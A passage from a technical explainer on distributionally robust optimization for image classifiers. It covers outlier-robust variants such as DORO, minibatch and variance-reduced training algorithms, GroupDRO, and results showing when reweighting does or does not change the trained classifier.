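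Their remedy starts from a model in which the training distribution is a mixture, with a share 1 − ε from a clean distribution P and a share ε from an arbitrary outlier distribution. The DORO risk is the smallest worst-case loss obtainable after removing a share ε of the training distribution. For a given model, the best choice is to remove the examples with the highest losses. Each training step then goes as follows:

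1. Draw a batch of n examples, compute their losses and sort them.
2. Leave out the ⌊εn⌋ examples with the highest losses.
3. On the rest, find the η that minimises the dual formula for CVaR or chi-squared DRO.
4. Hold η fixed and take a gradient step on the resulting loss.

In the ten-image example from the previous section, DORO with ε = 0.1 leaves out the severely corrupted image, whose loss is 2.0. CVaR with α = 0.2 over the other nine is 0.5 instead of 1.25, with all the weight on the two mildly corrupted images. Leaving the image out is right if its high loss came from a wrong label, but the risk is that the loss came from heavy noise, in which case DORO has discarded the only example of the corruption that DRO was meant to emphasise.

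Zhai and colleagues also tested the method on two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments-Wilds has 269,038 online comments, some of them toxic. The researchers scored each model by its average accuracy and by its lowest accuracy on any of the overlapping groups in the dataset. COMPAS had four groups, and each of the others had 16.

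| Method | COMPAS, average / worst group (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-squared DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

The clearest gain is for CVaR on CelebA, where DORO raised average accuracy by ten points and worst-group accuracy by almost six. It also made training steadier, reducing the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 to 4.0 points, though ERM's was only 0.7. DORO helped the chi-squared version less there, with a worst-group gain well inside the confidence intervals and slightly lower average accuracy.

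Training needs no group labels, but all these results depend on group labels in the validation set. Zhai and colleagues used them to choose α, ε and the stopping epoch, and found no satisfactory way to select a model without them.

### How large ε may be

The share of outliers is unknown in practice, so the user has to choose ε. Zhai and colleagues require ε to be at least the true share. On CelebA with α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and fell at larger ε, so they conjectured that about 0.5% of the data are outliers.

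CelebA's smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. At ε = 0.005, part of that group would remain even if every discarded photograph came from it. Level 5 of the Poisson mixture makes up only 0.3%, so the same ε could remove the whole level if its images had the highest losses. A value of ε that protects against wrong labels in one dataset may therefore remove the rarest corruption from another.

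The theory has a similar difficulty with rare groups. Suppose the p-th moment of the loss on clean data is finite for some p ≥ 2, and let σₚ be the p-th root of that moment. For the model that minimises the DORO risk with CVaR, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, state the guarantee as

CVaR on clean data ≤ best possible CVaR + 4σₚ · ε^(1 − 1/p) / α.

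For chi-squared DRO, the exponent of ε is ½ − 1/p, and p must exceed 2. If the losses are bounded, p can be arbitrarily large, so the error shrinks almost in proportion to ε for CVaR but only about in proportion to √ε for chi-squared DRO. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the contaminated data can improve these exponents in the worst case.

Another of their theorems bounds the loss of the worst group directly. If the smallest group has share α, its average loss on clean data is at most the larger of three times the DORO risk and (3σ₂/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)). For level 5 and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is about 100σ₂. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality already limits the average loss of any group with share α to σ₂/√α, here about 18σ₂, whatever the training method. The theorem can improve on this only if ε is below about α/9, which for level 5 means at most 16 outliers among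 50,000 images.

For chi-squared DRO, Zhai and colleagues set the radius to ½(1/α − 1)². This is large enough to cover every group of share α, but far larger than necessary for rare groups. At α = 0.003 it is about 55,000, compared with 166 in the table above. A larger ball lets the adversary put more weight on the highest remaining losses.

### Identifying outliers by their features

The guarantees for DORO apply to the model with the lowest DORO risk, but the algorithm may not find that model. Li and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm moves in the wrong direction when estimating the mean of d-dimensional normal data centred at zero, with squared distance as the loss. Setting α = 1 removes the DRO part, so DORO only leaves out the points with the highest losses.

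When d is large, nearly all clean points lie about √d from the centre. If a share ε of the data are outliers at a single point, also √d from the centre, they pull the mean slightly towards them. The algorithm starts at this contaminated mean, so the outliers are closer to its initial estimate than most clean points are. It leaves out clean points on the far side, which moves the mean further towards the outliers, and the process repeats. The error in the estimate is at least about ε√d, which is 1 for ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000.

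Li and colleagues instead use the positions of the data points. A small group of outliers can shift the mean substantially only if it also increases the variance in some direction. In the example, the outliers make up 1% of the data and their losses look ordinary, but they raise the variance along their direction from 1 to about 100. The estimator finds the direction with the largest variance, reduces the weight of the points farthest out along it, and repeats until it has removed a share of about 2ε.

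Li and colleagues' full method treats contaminated training data and a later shift in the test distribution as separate problems. An adversary may inspect the clean sample and replace any share ε < ½ of it with arbitrary examples, including mislabeled ones. The test distribution may then be any distribution within a Wasserstein-1 distance ρ of the clean one, which measures how far probability has to move in feature space. They avoid f-divergence balls because CVaR and related risk measures amplify the influence of extreme data points.

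The result covers linear predictors, whose output depends on the features x only through a weighted sum w·x. The loss must be a convex function of that sum and change by at most ζ times any change in it, as the logistic loss does with ζ = 1. The clean features must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Under these conditions the worst-case loss equals the ordinary average plus a penalty of ρζ times a norm of w. The algorithm minimises this sum, using the robust estimator wherever it needs an average of feature vectors. With a sample size of roughly d/ε, its worst-case loss exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times

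‖w*‖ · σ · ζ · √ε,

where w* is the optimal w. Reducing ε from 4% to 1% halves this bound, whereas collecting more data with the same ε does not reduce it further.

The algorithm takes ε as an input, so the user again needs to know the outlier share or an upper limit on it. The theorem also does not cover a deep network trained end to end, because the loss is not convex in the parameters. One could apply the method to the last layer of a network with fixed features if those features met the variance condition. Even then, it would not give level 5 extra weight, because its objective averages over the clean distribution. A robust mean may also suppress rare features, whether they come from bad data or severe noise.

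### Measuring the distance to corrupted images

If corrupted images are missing from the training set, the divergence from the training distribution is infinite regardless of how severe the corruption is. Stein and de Frutos propose a finite measure that compares ranks. In one dimension, it is based on how many of K numbers drawn from the reference distribution P are no larger than one number drawn from the distribution Q. If Q equals P, every count from 0 to K is equally likely. The measure is the f-divergence between the actual distribution of counts and this uniform one.

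An image has many dimensions, so the method projects the images onto random lines, each of which turns an image into a weighted sum of its pixel values. It computes the measure on every line and averages the results. Two image collections with no picture in common can still overlap on these lines. Stein and de Frutos prove that

rank measure ≤ average divergence over all lines ≤ full f-divergence,

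and that the first quantity never decreases as K grows.

They applied this to clean CIFAR-10 test images as P and CIFAR-10-C images as Q, with the halved chi-squared generator. For each corruption type and severity, they compared the measured value with values from shuffling the two sets together, and tested for a difference at the 1% level. The test detected corruption more often as the samples grew, and it reached high power in much less time than a test based on training a classifier. With 100 images from each set, the classifier-based test detected severe snow more reliably than JPEG compression or defocus blur.

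These experiments measure how often a test detects a difference. That rate depends on sample size as well as on the divergence, so it does not give a radius for training. In principle, apart from sampling error, a large rank measure proves that the corrupted distribution lies outside a given ball around the clean one. The full divergence may be much larger than the rank measure, however, so a small value does not prove that the corrupted distribution lies inside the ball.

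The choice of K also limits how large a difference the measure can register. The chi-squared measure reaches its maximum of K/2 when every count falls on the same value. At K = 64 the maximum is 32, far below the 166 needed for a level with a share of 0.3%. The measure handles rare extreme values particularly poorly. When Stein and de Frutos compared a heavy-tailed distribution with a normal one in one dimension, the measure recovered 21% of the true KL divergence at K = 32 and 52% at K = 512. They also warn that a finite number of random lines can miss differences confined to a few directions or to complex dependence between pixels.

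## Computing the worst-case weights during training

An image's worst-case weight depends on the losses of all the other images as well as its own, so an exact method has to compute every loss before it can change the parameters. For a chi-squared ball, one exact step goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every training image.
2. Find the threshold η below which images get no weight.
3. Give image i the weight max(ℓᵢ − η, 0), divided by the average of this quantity over the training set.
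4. Take a gradient step on the weighted average loss, treating the weights as constants.

The weights in step 3 average 1 for any η, and they become more unequal as η rises. With the halved generator, the ball limits the average squared weight to 1 + 2ρ, so step 2 searches for the η that reaches this limit. It uses bisection, which repeatedly tries the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that contains the solution.

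In the earlier example, seven of the ten images have a loss of 0.1, two have 0.5 and one has 2.0. At ρ = 0.5, the average squared weight must equal 2. It is 3.34 at η = 0 and 1.17 at η = −1, so the solution lies between these two values of η. The average is 1.42 at η = −0.5 and 1.83 at η = −0.25, and the search converges to about −0.20. Halving an interval of length 1 twenty times reduces its length to about a millionth. KL requires a similar search for the temperature, while CVaR only requires sorting the losses.

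Bisection takes negligible time even for 50,000 losses. Running the network on 50,000 images for a single parameter update takes much longer, and ordinary training with minibatches of 128 makes 391 updates in one pass over the same data. Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2024), in *DRAGO*, point out that sampling images at random does not remove the need for this full pass. Computing the gradient of one image takes little time, but computing its exact weight still requires all n losses.

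For convex losses with bounded gradients, the exact method comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Each step requires a full pass over the data.

### Alternating descent and ascent

One way to avoid the full pass is to keep a weight for every image in memory and change it gradually. Namkoong and Duchi developed an algorithm of this type in 2016. A simple version draws one image i uniformly at random and makes two updates,

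θ ← θ − γ · wᵢ∇ℓᵢ,

wᵢ ← wᵢ + δ · ℓᵢ,

where γ and δ are step sizes. It then replaces the list of weights with the nearest list inside the ball. Averaged over the random draw, the second update moves the weights in the direction of the full list of losses, although each step computes only one of them.

Suppose δ = 0.5, all ten weights start at 1, and the algorithm draws the severely corrupted image. Its weight rises to 2. Subtracting 0.1 from every weight restores the average to 1, leaving 1.9 for the severe image and 0.9 for each of the others. These weights lie well inside the ball of radius 0.5, so they need no further correction.

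For convex losses with bounded gradients, the error of the average of θ over T steps shrinks as 1/√T. The constants matter, though, because in a training set of 50,000 the algorithm draws a given image only about once per pass. With δ = 0.01, the weight of an image whose loss stays at 2.0 grows by about 0.02 per pass, so it takes about 150 passes to rise from 1 to 4. A larger δ speeds this up, but the weights then depend more on which images the algorithm drew recently.

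### Gradient descent on the dual formula

The dual formula, with λ and η in place of the n weights, is an average over images, so a minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Let wᵢ be the provisional weight that the weight rule assigns to image i at the current λ and η. With averages taken over the minibatch, the updates are

θ ← θ − γ · average of wᵢ∇ℓᵢ,

η ← η + γ · (average of wᵢ − 1),

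λ ← λ + γ · (average of f(wᵢ) − ρ).

If the provisional weights average more than 1, η rises and lowers them all. If their divergence exceeds ρ, λ rises and brings them closer to 1. Once η and λ have settled, the weights satisfy the two constraints on average, but early in training they may violate both.

The provisional weights can also become very large, because no constraint on them is enforced within a single batch. With KL, an image whose loss exceeds η by 5 gets a weight of about 22,000 at λ = 0.5, and the update from one such image can undo many useful steps. The gradient also changes faster where it is already large, so a step size that works in most places may be much too large in others.

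Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address this problem for smooth, possibly non-convex losses in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They analyse θ and the dual variable separately, and their algorithm clips gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. It needs a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/ε⁴ to reach a point where the gradient has length at most ε. An earlier algorithm by Jin and colleagues (2021) achieved the same rate, but it used normalised steps and momentum and required a more complicated analysis.

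A second algorithm by Zhang and colleagues reduces the noise in the gradient estimates and lowers the number of gradient computations to the order of 1/ε³. Halving ε then takes eight times as many instead of sixteen. In numerical tests, Zhang and colleagues found that both of their algorithms did better than the one by Jin and colleagues. The guarantee is weaker than those for convex losses, because a point with a small gradient may not be close to the best classifier.

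### Solving the problem inside each minibatch

A simpler approach is to treat each minibatch as the whole training set. The algorithm computes the b losses in the batch, finds the worst-case weights for those b images, and uses these weights to take a gradient step. It stores nothing between steps and adds only a few lines to an ordinary training program.

The drawback is that the batch's worst-case loss is a biased estimate. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that on average it never exceeds the true worst-case loss, and bounds how far it can fall short. For losses between 0 and B, the bounds up to constant factors are:

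| Objective | Bound on the shortfall at batch size b |
|---|---|
| CVaR | B · min(1, 1/√(αb)) |
| Chi-squared ball of radius ρ | B · √((1 + ρ) · log b / b) |
| Chi-squared penalty with fixed λ | B² / (λb) |

The last row covers a variant that fixes the penalty coefficient λ in advance instead of the radius. Doubling the batch size halves this variant's bound, whereas halving the CVaR bound requires a batch four times as large.

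The bias arises because the dual formula for the full data uses a single η for every image, while each minibatch uses whichever η gives the lowest value on that batch. The average of these separate minima is at most the minimum of the average. With the ten images and α = 0.2, the true CVaR is 1.25. Batches of five images drawn without replacement give 1.22 on average, but batches of two give only 0.61, because four out of five do not contain the severe image.

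Longer training does not remove this bias. Mehta and colleagues explain that the method converges to the right answer only if the batch size grows with the required precision, and that once the batch is as large as the training set, it becomes the exact method again.

### How often a minibatch contains level 5

Minibatch selection works poorly when the hardest images are rare. In the Poisson mixture, level 5 makes up 0.3% of the data, so a random batch of 128 has about a 68% chance (0.997¹²⁸) of containing no level-5 images, a 26% chance of containing exactly one, and a 6% chance of containing more than one.

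Suppose the level-5 images always have the highest losses, and the user sets α = 0.003 so that CVaR trains on them alone. In a batch of 128, αb is 0.38, less than one image, so all the weight goes to the image with the highest loss. In 68% of batches that image comes from another level. Larger batches help, but slowly:

| Batch size | Batches without level 5 | Average share of the weight on level 5 |
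|---|---|---|
| 128 | 68% | 32% |
| 256 | 46% | 54% |
| 512 | 21% | 67% |
| 1,024 | 5% | 78% |
| All the data | – | 100% |

At α = 0.003 and b = 128, the CVaR bound in the previous table is B, so it does not rule out the batch estimate missing the whole worst-case loss. Reducing the bound to a tenth of B would take a batch of about 33,000 images, ignoring constants.

A milder ball reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a chi-squared ball with ρ = 0.5, the adversary can give level-5 images at most 5.8% of the total weight when it reweights the whole dataset. When it reweights batches of 128 images, this maximum averages 3.3%, because most batches contain no level-5 images.

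*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* also gives a bound of G/b that does not depend on the size of the uncertainty set. It applies if the losses, sorted in increasing order and plotted against the fraction of the data covered, have a slope of at most G. A rare, severe corruption level makes G large. For example, if the losses rise by 2 within the top 0.3% of the data, G is at least 667, and the bound at b = 128 is above 5.

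Gradient descent on the dual avoids the bias but still depends on rare images. Suppose η for the CVaR problem lies just above the losses of levels 0 to 4. Then the 68% of batches without level-5 images give a gradient of zero for θ. In the other batches, each level-5 image has a weight of 333, which makes the gradient very large. The gradient is correct on average but varies widely between batches.

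A multilevel estimator reduces the minibatch bias without using a huge batch at every step. It starts from the gradient on an ordinary batch of 128 and sometimes adds a correction from a larger one:

1. Choose a level j from 1 to 8 with probability 1/2ʲ. With the small remaining probability, add no correction.
2. Draw 128 · 2ʲ images and compute the worst-case gradient on all of them together.
3. Split them into two halves, compute the worst-case gradient on each half separately and average the two.
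4. Subtract the second result from the first, multiply the difference by 2ʲ and add it to the ordinary gradient.

On average, the corrections add up to the difference between the estimates from a batch of 128 and one of 32,768, so the result has only the bias of the larger batch. Each level adds an average of 128 images per step, because a batch twice as large comes up half as often. An average step therefore uses 1,152 images, nine times the ordinary number. But the corrections are noisy, since the estimator multiplies the rarest correction by 256.

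### Drawing hard images more often

The previous two methods draw images uniformly and then change their weights. Hardness-weighted sampling changes how often the algorithm draws each image. It stores the most recent loss of every training image and fills each minibatch by drawing image i with probability

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / [the sum of exp(ℓⱼ/λ) over all images].

The training algorithm samples images with probabilities given by a softmax of their stored losses at temperature λ. It then takes an ordinary unweighted gradient step and updates the stored losses of the images in the batch. The softmax probability of image i equals its KL worst-case share, so if the stored losses were up to date, the average gradient would be exactly the worst-case one. Computing the probabilities takes little time compared with running the network.

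This method handles rare images much better. If the level-5 losses exceed the others by 3 and the temperature is 1, each level-5 image is about 20 times as likely to enter a batch as any other image. Level 5 then makes up 5.7% of the draws, or about seven images in a batch of 128, and fewer than one batch in a thousand contains no level-5 images. Mislabeled images with equally high losses become more frequent by the same factor.

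The stored losses go out of date as the network changes. An image with a low stored loss rarely enters a batch, so if the network later starts to misclassify it, its stored loss may stay too low for a long time. At a temperature of 0.1, lowering an image's stored loss by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely to be drawn. The radius also varies during training, because the user fixes λ instead of ρ. If the network eventually fits every training image, the losses all approach zero and the draws become nearly uniform again.

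Medical-imaging researchers have tried the method on segmentation, which means marking which parts of a scan belong to which structure. It made one network more robust to unusual anatomy in magnetic resonance scans of fetal brains, and another more robust to differences in how hospitals scan brain tumours. These variations differ from noise or compression, so the gains may not carry over to corrupted photographs.

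### GroupDRO: one weight for each severity level

If the training data include severity labels, the adversary can weight the six levels instead of 50,000 separate images. GroupDRO gives each level g a share q_g of the objective, starting at 1/6. At every step it computes the average loss L_g of each level in the batch and updates the share by

q_g ← q_g · exp(γL_g), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all levels.

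The algorithm then takes a gradient step on Σ_g q_g L_g. All images within a level have the same weight, so a single mislabelled image cannot receive much weight. For convex losses with bounded gradients, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters converges to its optimum at rate 1/√T.

The update omits the radius ρ, so the adversary may choose any shares that add up to 1, including a share of 1 for one level. The step size γ only determines how quickly it reaches them. Suppose level 5 has a loss of 2.0, the other five levels have losses of 0.1 each, and γ is 0.1. If the losses stay the same, level 5's share is 90% after 20 steps and 99.96% after 50.

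During actual training, the loss on level 5 would fall as its share grew, and the weight might settle across several levels. But if level 5 is the hardest level for all parameters, its share keeps growing towards 1. This can happen only if the f-divergence ball is large enough to contain the distribution with all its weight on level 5, which for KL requires a radius of at least 5.8.

Random minibatches also affect GroupDRO, since 68% of batches of 128 provide no estimate of L₅. If the program counts the missing loss as zero, a true level-5 loss of 0.3 averages about 0.096 per step. Level 5's share of the weight would then shrink relative to a common level with a loss of 0.1, although its true loss is three times as high. Drawing the same number of images from each level prevents this, but it repeats the few level-5 images very often.

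### Drago and variance reduction

The methods so far need many steps for a precise answer partly because their gradient estimates stay noisy even close to the solution. Mehta and colleagues reduce this noise in an algorithm called Drago. It solves the penalised problem

minimise over θ: the maximum over w of (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ − λ · D_f(Q‖P) + (μ/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where Q is the distribution with weights w. The user fixes λ and μ in advance and may also restrict w to an uncertainty set.

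Drago keeps tables of past losses, weights and gradients for all n images. To estimate the current gradient, it sums the stored gradients, multiplied by their stored weights, and corrects the total with new values computed on a random block of b images. It then updates θ, replaces the stored losses and gradients of one block, and updates the weights using a loss estimate built the same way. It cycles through the blocks in a fixed order when replacing entries, so none becomes too old. As θ settles, the stored values approach the new ones, and the noise from the random block disappears.

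The number of steps needed for a precision of ε is then proportional to

[n/b + κL/μ + (n/b) · √(nG²/(μλ))] · log(1/ε),

where G limits the gradient of each loss, L limits how fast that gradient changes, and κ is the largest weight in the uncertainty set. Going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.0001 doubles this number. With a method that needs 1/ε² steps, the same improvement takes 10,000 times as many.

An earlier variance-reduced method by the same research group, for CVaR and related measures, achieved a comparable rate only if λ was at least proportional to n. Drago achieves its rate for any positive λ, although it is still slow when λ is small. The rate does not apply at λ = 0, because the worst-case loss can have kinks where the adversary's best weights jump. Mehta and colleagues note that κ stays bounded as n grows for the usual uncertainty sets. However, κ is still large for rare corruptions.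 For example, it is at least 333 for a set that contains the distribution on level 5 alone.

In this form, the algorithm needs too much memory for a typical image classifier. A ResNet-18 network has about 11 million parameters, and storing a gradient of that length for each of 50,000 images would take about 2.2 terabytes. Linear models avoid this problem because each gradient is a single number times the image's features, so only that number has to be stored.

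### Which assumptions a deep image classifier meets

Each guarantee requires conditions on the loss, and a deep network trained with cross-entropy meets few of them without changes:

| Assumption | Where it applies | Deep image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss convex in θ | Exact method, descent–ascent, GroupDRO, Drago | No, unless only the last layer is trained |
| Bounded gradients | The same methods | Only with restrictions such as bounded parameters |
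| Loss between 0 and B | Minibatch bias bounds | No, unless the user caps the loss |
| Smooth loss | Drago, Zhang and colleagues | Not with ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero |
| Added term (μ/2) · ‖θ‖² | Drago | Yes, through weight decay |

Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, has exactly the form that Drago requires. However, its effect in the proof depends on the losses being convex, and adding it to a non-convex loss does not generally make the sum convex. Capping the loss at B matters when corruption is severe, because an image whose loss exceeds the cap contributes no gradient. The network then stops learning from that image even if the adversary gives it a large weight.

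The result of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to deep learning because it does not require convexity. A network with smooth activations instead of ReLUs satisfies the smoothness condition, at least while its parameters stay within a bounded region.

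## Whether reweighting changes the trained classifier

Even exact worst-case weights may leave a classifier's predictions much the same as ordinary training would. This can happen because test accuracy counts all errors equally and because a large network can fit every training image regardless of its weight.

### Worst-case error depends only on ordinary error

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball depends only on the ordinary error rate, and increases with it until the worst-case error reaches 1. ERM and DRO therefore have the same minimisers if the best classifier's worst-case error is below 1.

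For the chi-squared generator f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the proof takes a few lines. Let R be the ordinary error rate and q the share of the total weight on misclassified images. By Jensen's inequality, unequal weights among the misclassified images use up divergence without raising q, and the same holds among the correctly classified ones. The adversary can therefore give every misclassified image the weight q/R and every other image (1 − q)/(1 − R). The divergence is then

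½ · [R · (q/R − 1)² + (1 − R) · ((1 − q)/(1 − R) − 1)²] = (q − R)² / (2R(1 − R)).

Setting this equal to ρ gives the worst-case error

q = R + √(2ρR(1 − R)),

which reaches 1 at R = 1/(1 + 2ρ) and stays there.

Below that point, q increases with R. For R up to ½, the first term rises and the square root does not fall. For larger R, the square root falls with slope −√(2ρ) · (2R − 1)/(2√(R(1 − R))). But R < 1/(1 + 2ρ) implies √(2ρ) < √((1 − R)/R), so this slope is above −(2R − 1)/(2R), which is above −1. Since the first term has slope 1, the total slope is positive.

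At ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 20% becomes a worst-case error of 60%, and any ordinary error of 50% or more becomes 100%. In larger balls, the worst case reaches 100% at much lower ordinary errors. At the radius of 166 that level 5 needs, every classifier with an ordinary error above 0.3% has a worst-case error of 100%, because the ball contains distributions made up entirely of images the classifier gets wrong.

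Suppose classifier A gets 10% of the images wrong at every severity level, while classifier B gets every level-5 image wrong but only 9.7% of the others. On the Poisson mixture, both have an ordinary error of 10%, so at ρ = 0.5 both have a worst-case error of 40%, although B is useless in severe noise. Hu and colleagues point out that selecting hyperparameters by worst-case error therefore means selecting those with the lowest ordinary error.

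Later work has confirmed and extended this equivalence. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, proved similar results for quantiles of the loss and for the exponentially tilted average that corresponds to DRO with a KL penalty. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss take the equivalence as given and study how much data a low worst-case error requires. At ρ = 0.5, a worst-case error of 10% requires an ordinary error of about 0.85%. If some available classifier makes no errors, the number of samples ordinary learning needs to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε. With a chi-squared ball, the number grows as the larger of 1/ε and ρ/ε², so halving a small worst-case error takes four times as much data instead of twice.

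### Training with cross-entropy

Neural networks train on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, so the equivalence for the 0–1 loss doesn't settle what DRO does in practice. Hu and colleagues proved two more theorems about surrogate losses.

One theorem assumes that the training distribution is fully known, that the model can represent any function and that the generator f is differentiable. It also assumes that the loss treats all classes alike and that minimising its average leads to the most probable class. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. Under these assumptions, at least one DRO solution predicts the most probable class under the training distribution for practically every image, as ERM would. Every other DRO solution gives the same predictions wherever the worst-case distribution has any weight.

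With a model this flexible, DRO can change the classifier's confidence but not its answer. Suppose a badly blurred photograph shows a frog with probability 70% and a truck with probability 30%, but the DRO classifier predicts "truck". Its loss is then higher when the label is "frog", so the adversary gives that label at least as much weight as "truck". "Frog" therefore remains the more probable label after reweighting, and the best classifier for the reweighted data predicts "frog", which contradicts the assumption. Because the model can treat every image separately, accuracy on severe noise never reduces accuracy on clean images, and there is no trade-off for the weights to change.

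The other theorem covers finite data and limited models, including deep networks, but only if the model outputs a single number, as in binary classification. It shows that any stationary point of DRO training, where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The derivative of the steeper loss is the original derivative times the worst-case weight, which never decreases as the loss rises. For example, a KL ball at temperature 1 turns the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) into a multiple of the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. For an image with m = −5, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss about 148.

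The steeper loss still trains the classifier to predict the most probable class if images on the decision boundary keep some weight. KL always gives them some weight, but chi-squared and CVaR give them none when the threshold exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, the logistic loss at the boundary. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO in classification still optimizes the classifier for the training distribution, but with a loss more sensitive to outliers.

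That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because two losses with the same ideal classifier can lead a limited model to different ones. In Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment, for example, chi-squared DRO made a linear classifier much better on the rare typewritten digits. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of Hu and colleagues as a collapse to ERM under classification losses, which is accurate for the 0–1 loss but too strong for cross-entropy with a limited model. The paper's own analysis shows that such equivalences can depend on the loss. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, has the same solution as ERM in linear least squares, but the two can differ under cross-entropy.

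### Restricting the adversary to groups

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each image separately, so they let it weight only groups of images. The user sorts the training data into groups, for example by class or source, and assumes that only the groups' shares will change at test time. An f-divergence ball limits how unequal the group weights may be, whereas GroupDRO as described earlier has no such limit.

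With the halved chi-squared generator, and a radius small enough to keep every group's weight positive, the worst-case error is

R + √(2ρ) · (standard deviation of the groups' error rates),

where each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. If the groups are the six severity levels, classifier A has no spread between groups, so its worst-case error at ρ = 0.5 is 10%. For classifier B the spread is 4.9 points and the worst-case error is 14.9%. The group version therefore prefers A, while the version without groups rates them equally.

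In their experiments, Hu and colleagues trained linear models with cross-entropy on eight datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5. In some tests they merged the original classes into broader ones and used the original classes as groups. Each cell below gives the ordinary error and then the worst-case error over groups, both in per cent, for the three datasets that they turned into binary problems in this way:

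| Dataset | ERM | DRO over single examples | DRO over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 13.3 / 22.6 | 13.7 / 23.2 | 17.3 / 19.9 |
| Letter | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
| Satimage | 36.4 / 62.1 | 44.2 / 66.2 | 40.7 / 50.5 |

DRO over groups had the lowest worst-case group error in eleven of the twelve comparisons and practically tied with ERM in the other. DRO over single examples had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve, and a lower worst-case group error in only two. The comparison favours DRO over groups, because worst-case group error is computed with the same groups, divergence and radius as that method's training objective. DRO over groups can also raise the ordinary error substantially, and on Letter it almost doubled.

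### Networks that fit every training image

Large networks can often fit all their training data, which linear models usually can't. If the loss is close to zero on every image, the weighted average loss is also close to zero under every moderate reweighting, so the ERM solution is already nearly optimal for DRO. The same is true when DRO reweights groups instead of images, because each group's average loss is also close to zero.

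Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied GroupDRO in this situation. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images that combine photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appear on water, and the smallest group consists of 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the smallest group consists of 1,387 blond men. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy in per cent:

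| Training | Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
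| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With standard training, both methods correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. GroupDRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, both networks fitted the training set perfectly and GroupDRO still raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, so reweighting can have a lasting effect despite a perfect fit.

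For the strong setting, Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight-decay coefficient from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The networks could then no longer fit all the training data. Training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% with ERM but stayed at 97.5% with GroupDRO. Regularisation alone made ERM much worse on the rare group. It helped GroupDRO because raising accuracy on one group now lowered it on another, and the weights determined the balance. Strong weight decay did not help BERT, but early stopping did.

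Small groups still tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a tuned constant. With strong weight decay, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. In a Poisson mixture of 50,000 images, the added term would be about eleven times as large for images at corruption level 5 as for clean images.

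On the image tasks, fixed weights achieved much of GroupDRO's gain over ERM. After tuning each method more widely, Sagawa and colleagues compared GroupDRO with training that samples equally from every group. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for equal sampling and 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM. For convex losses, some fixed weighting always has the DRO solution among its minimisers, but Sagawa and colleagues give an example with a non-convex loss where no fixed weighting does.

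### Why different weights can lead to the same solution

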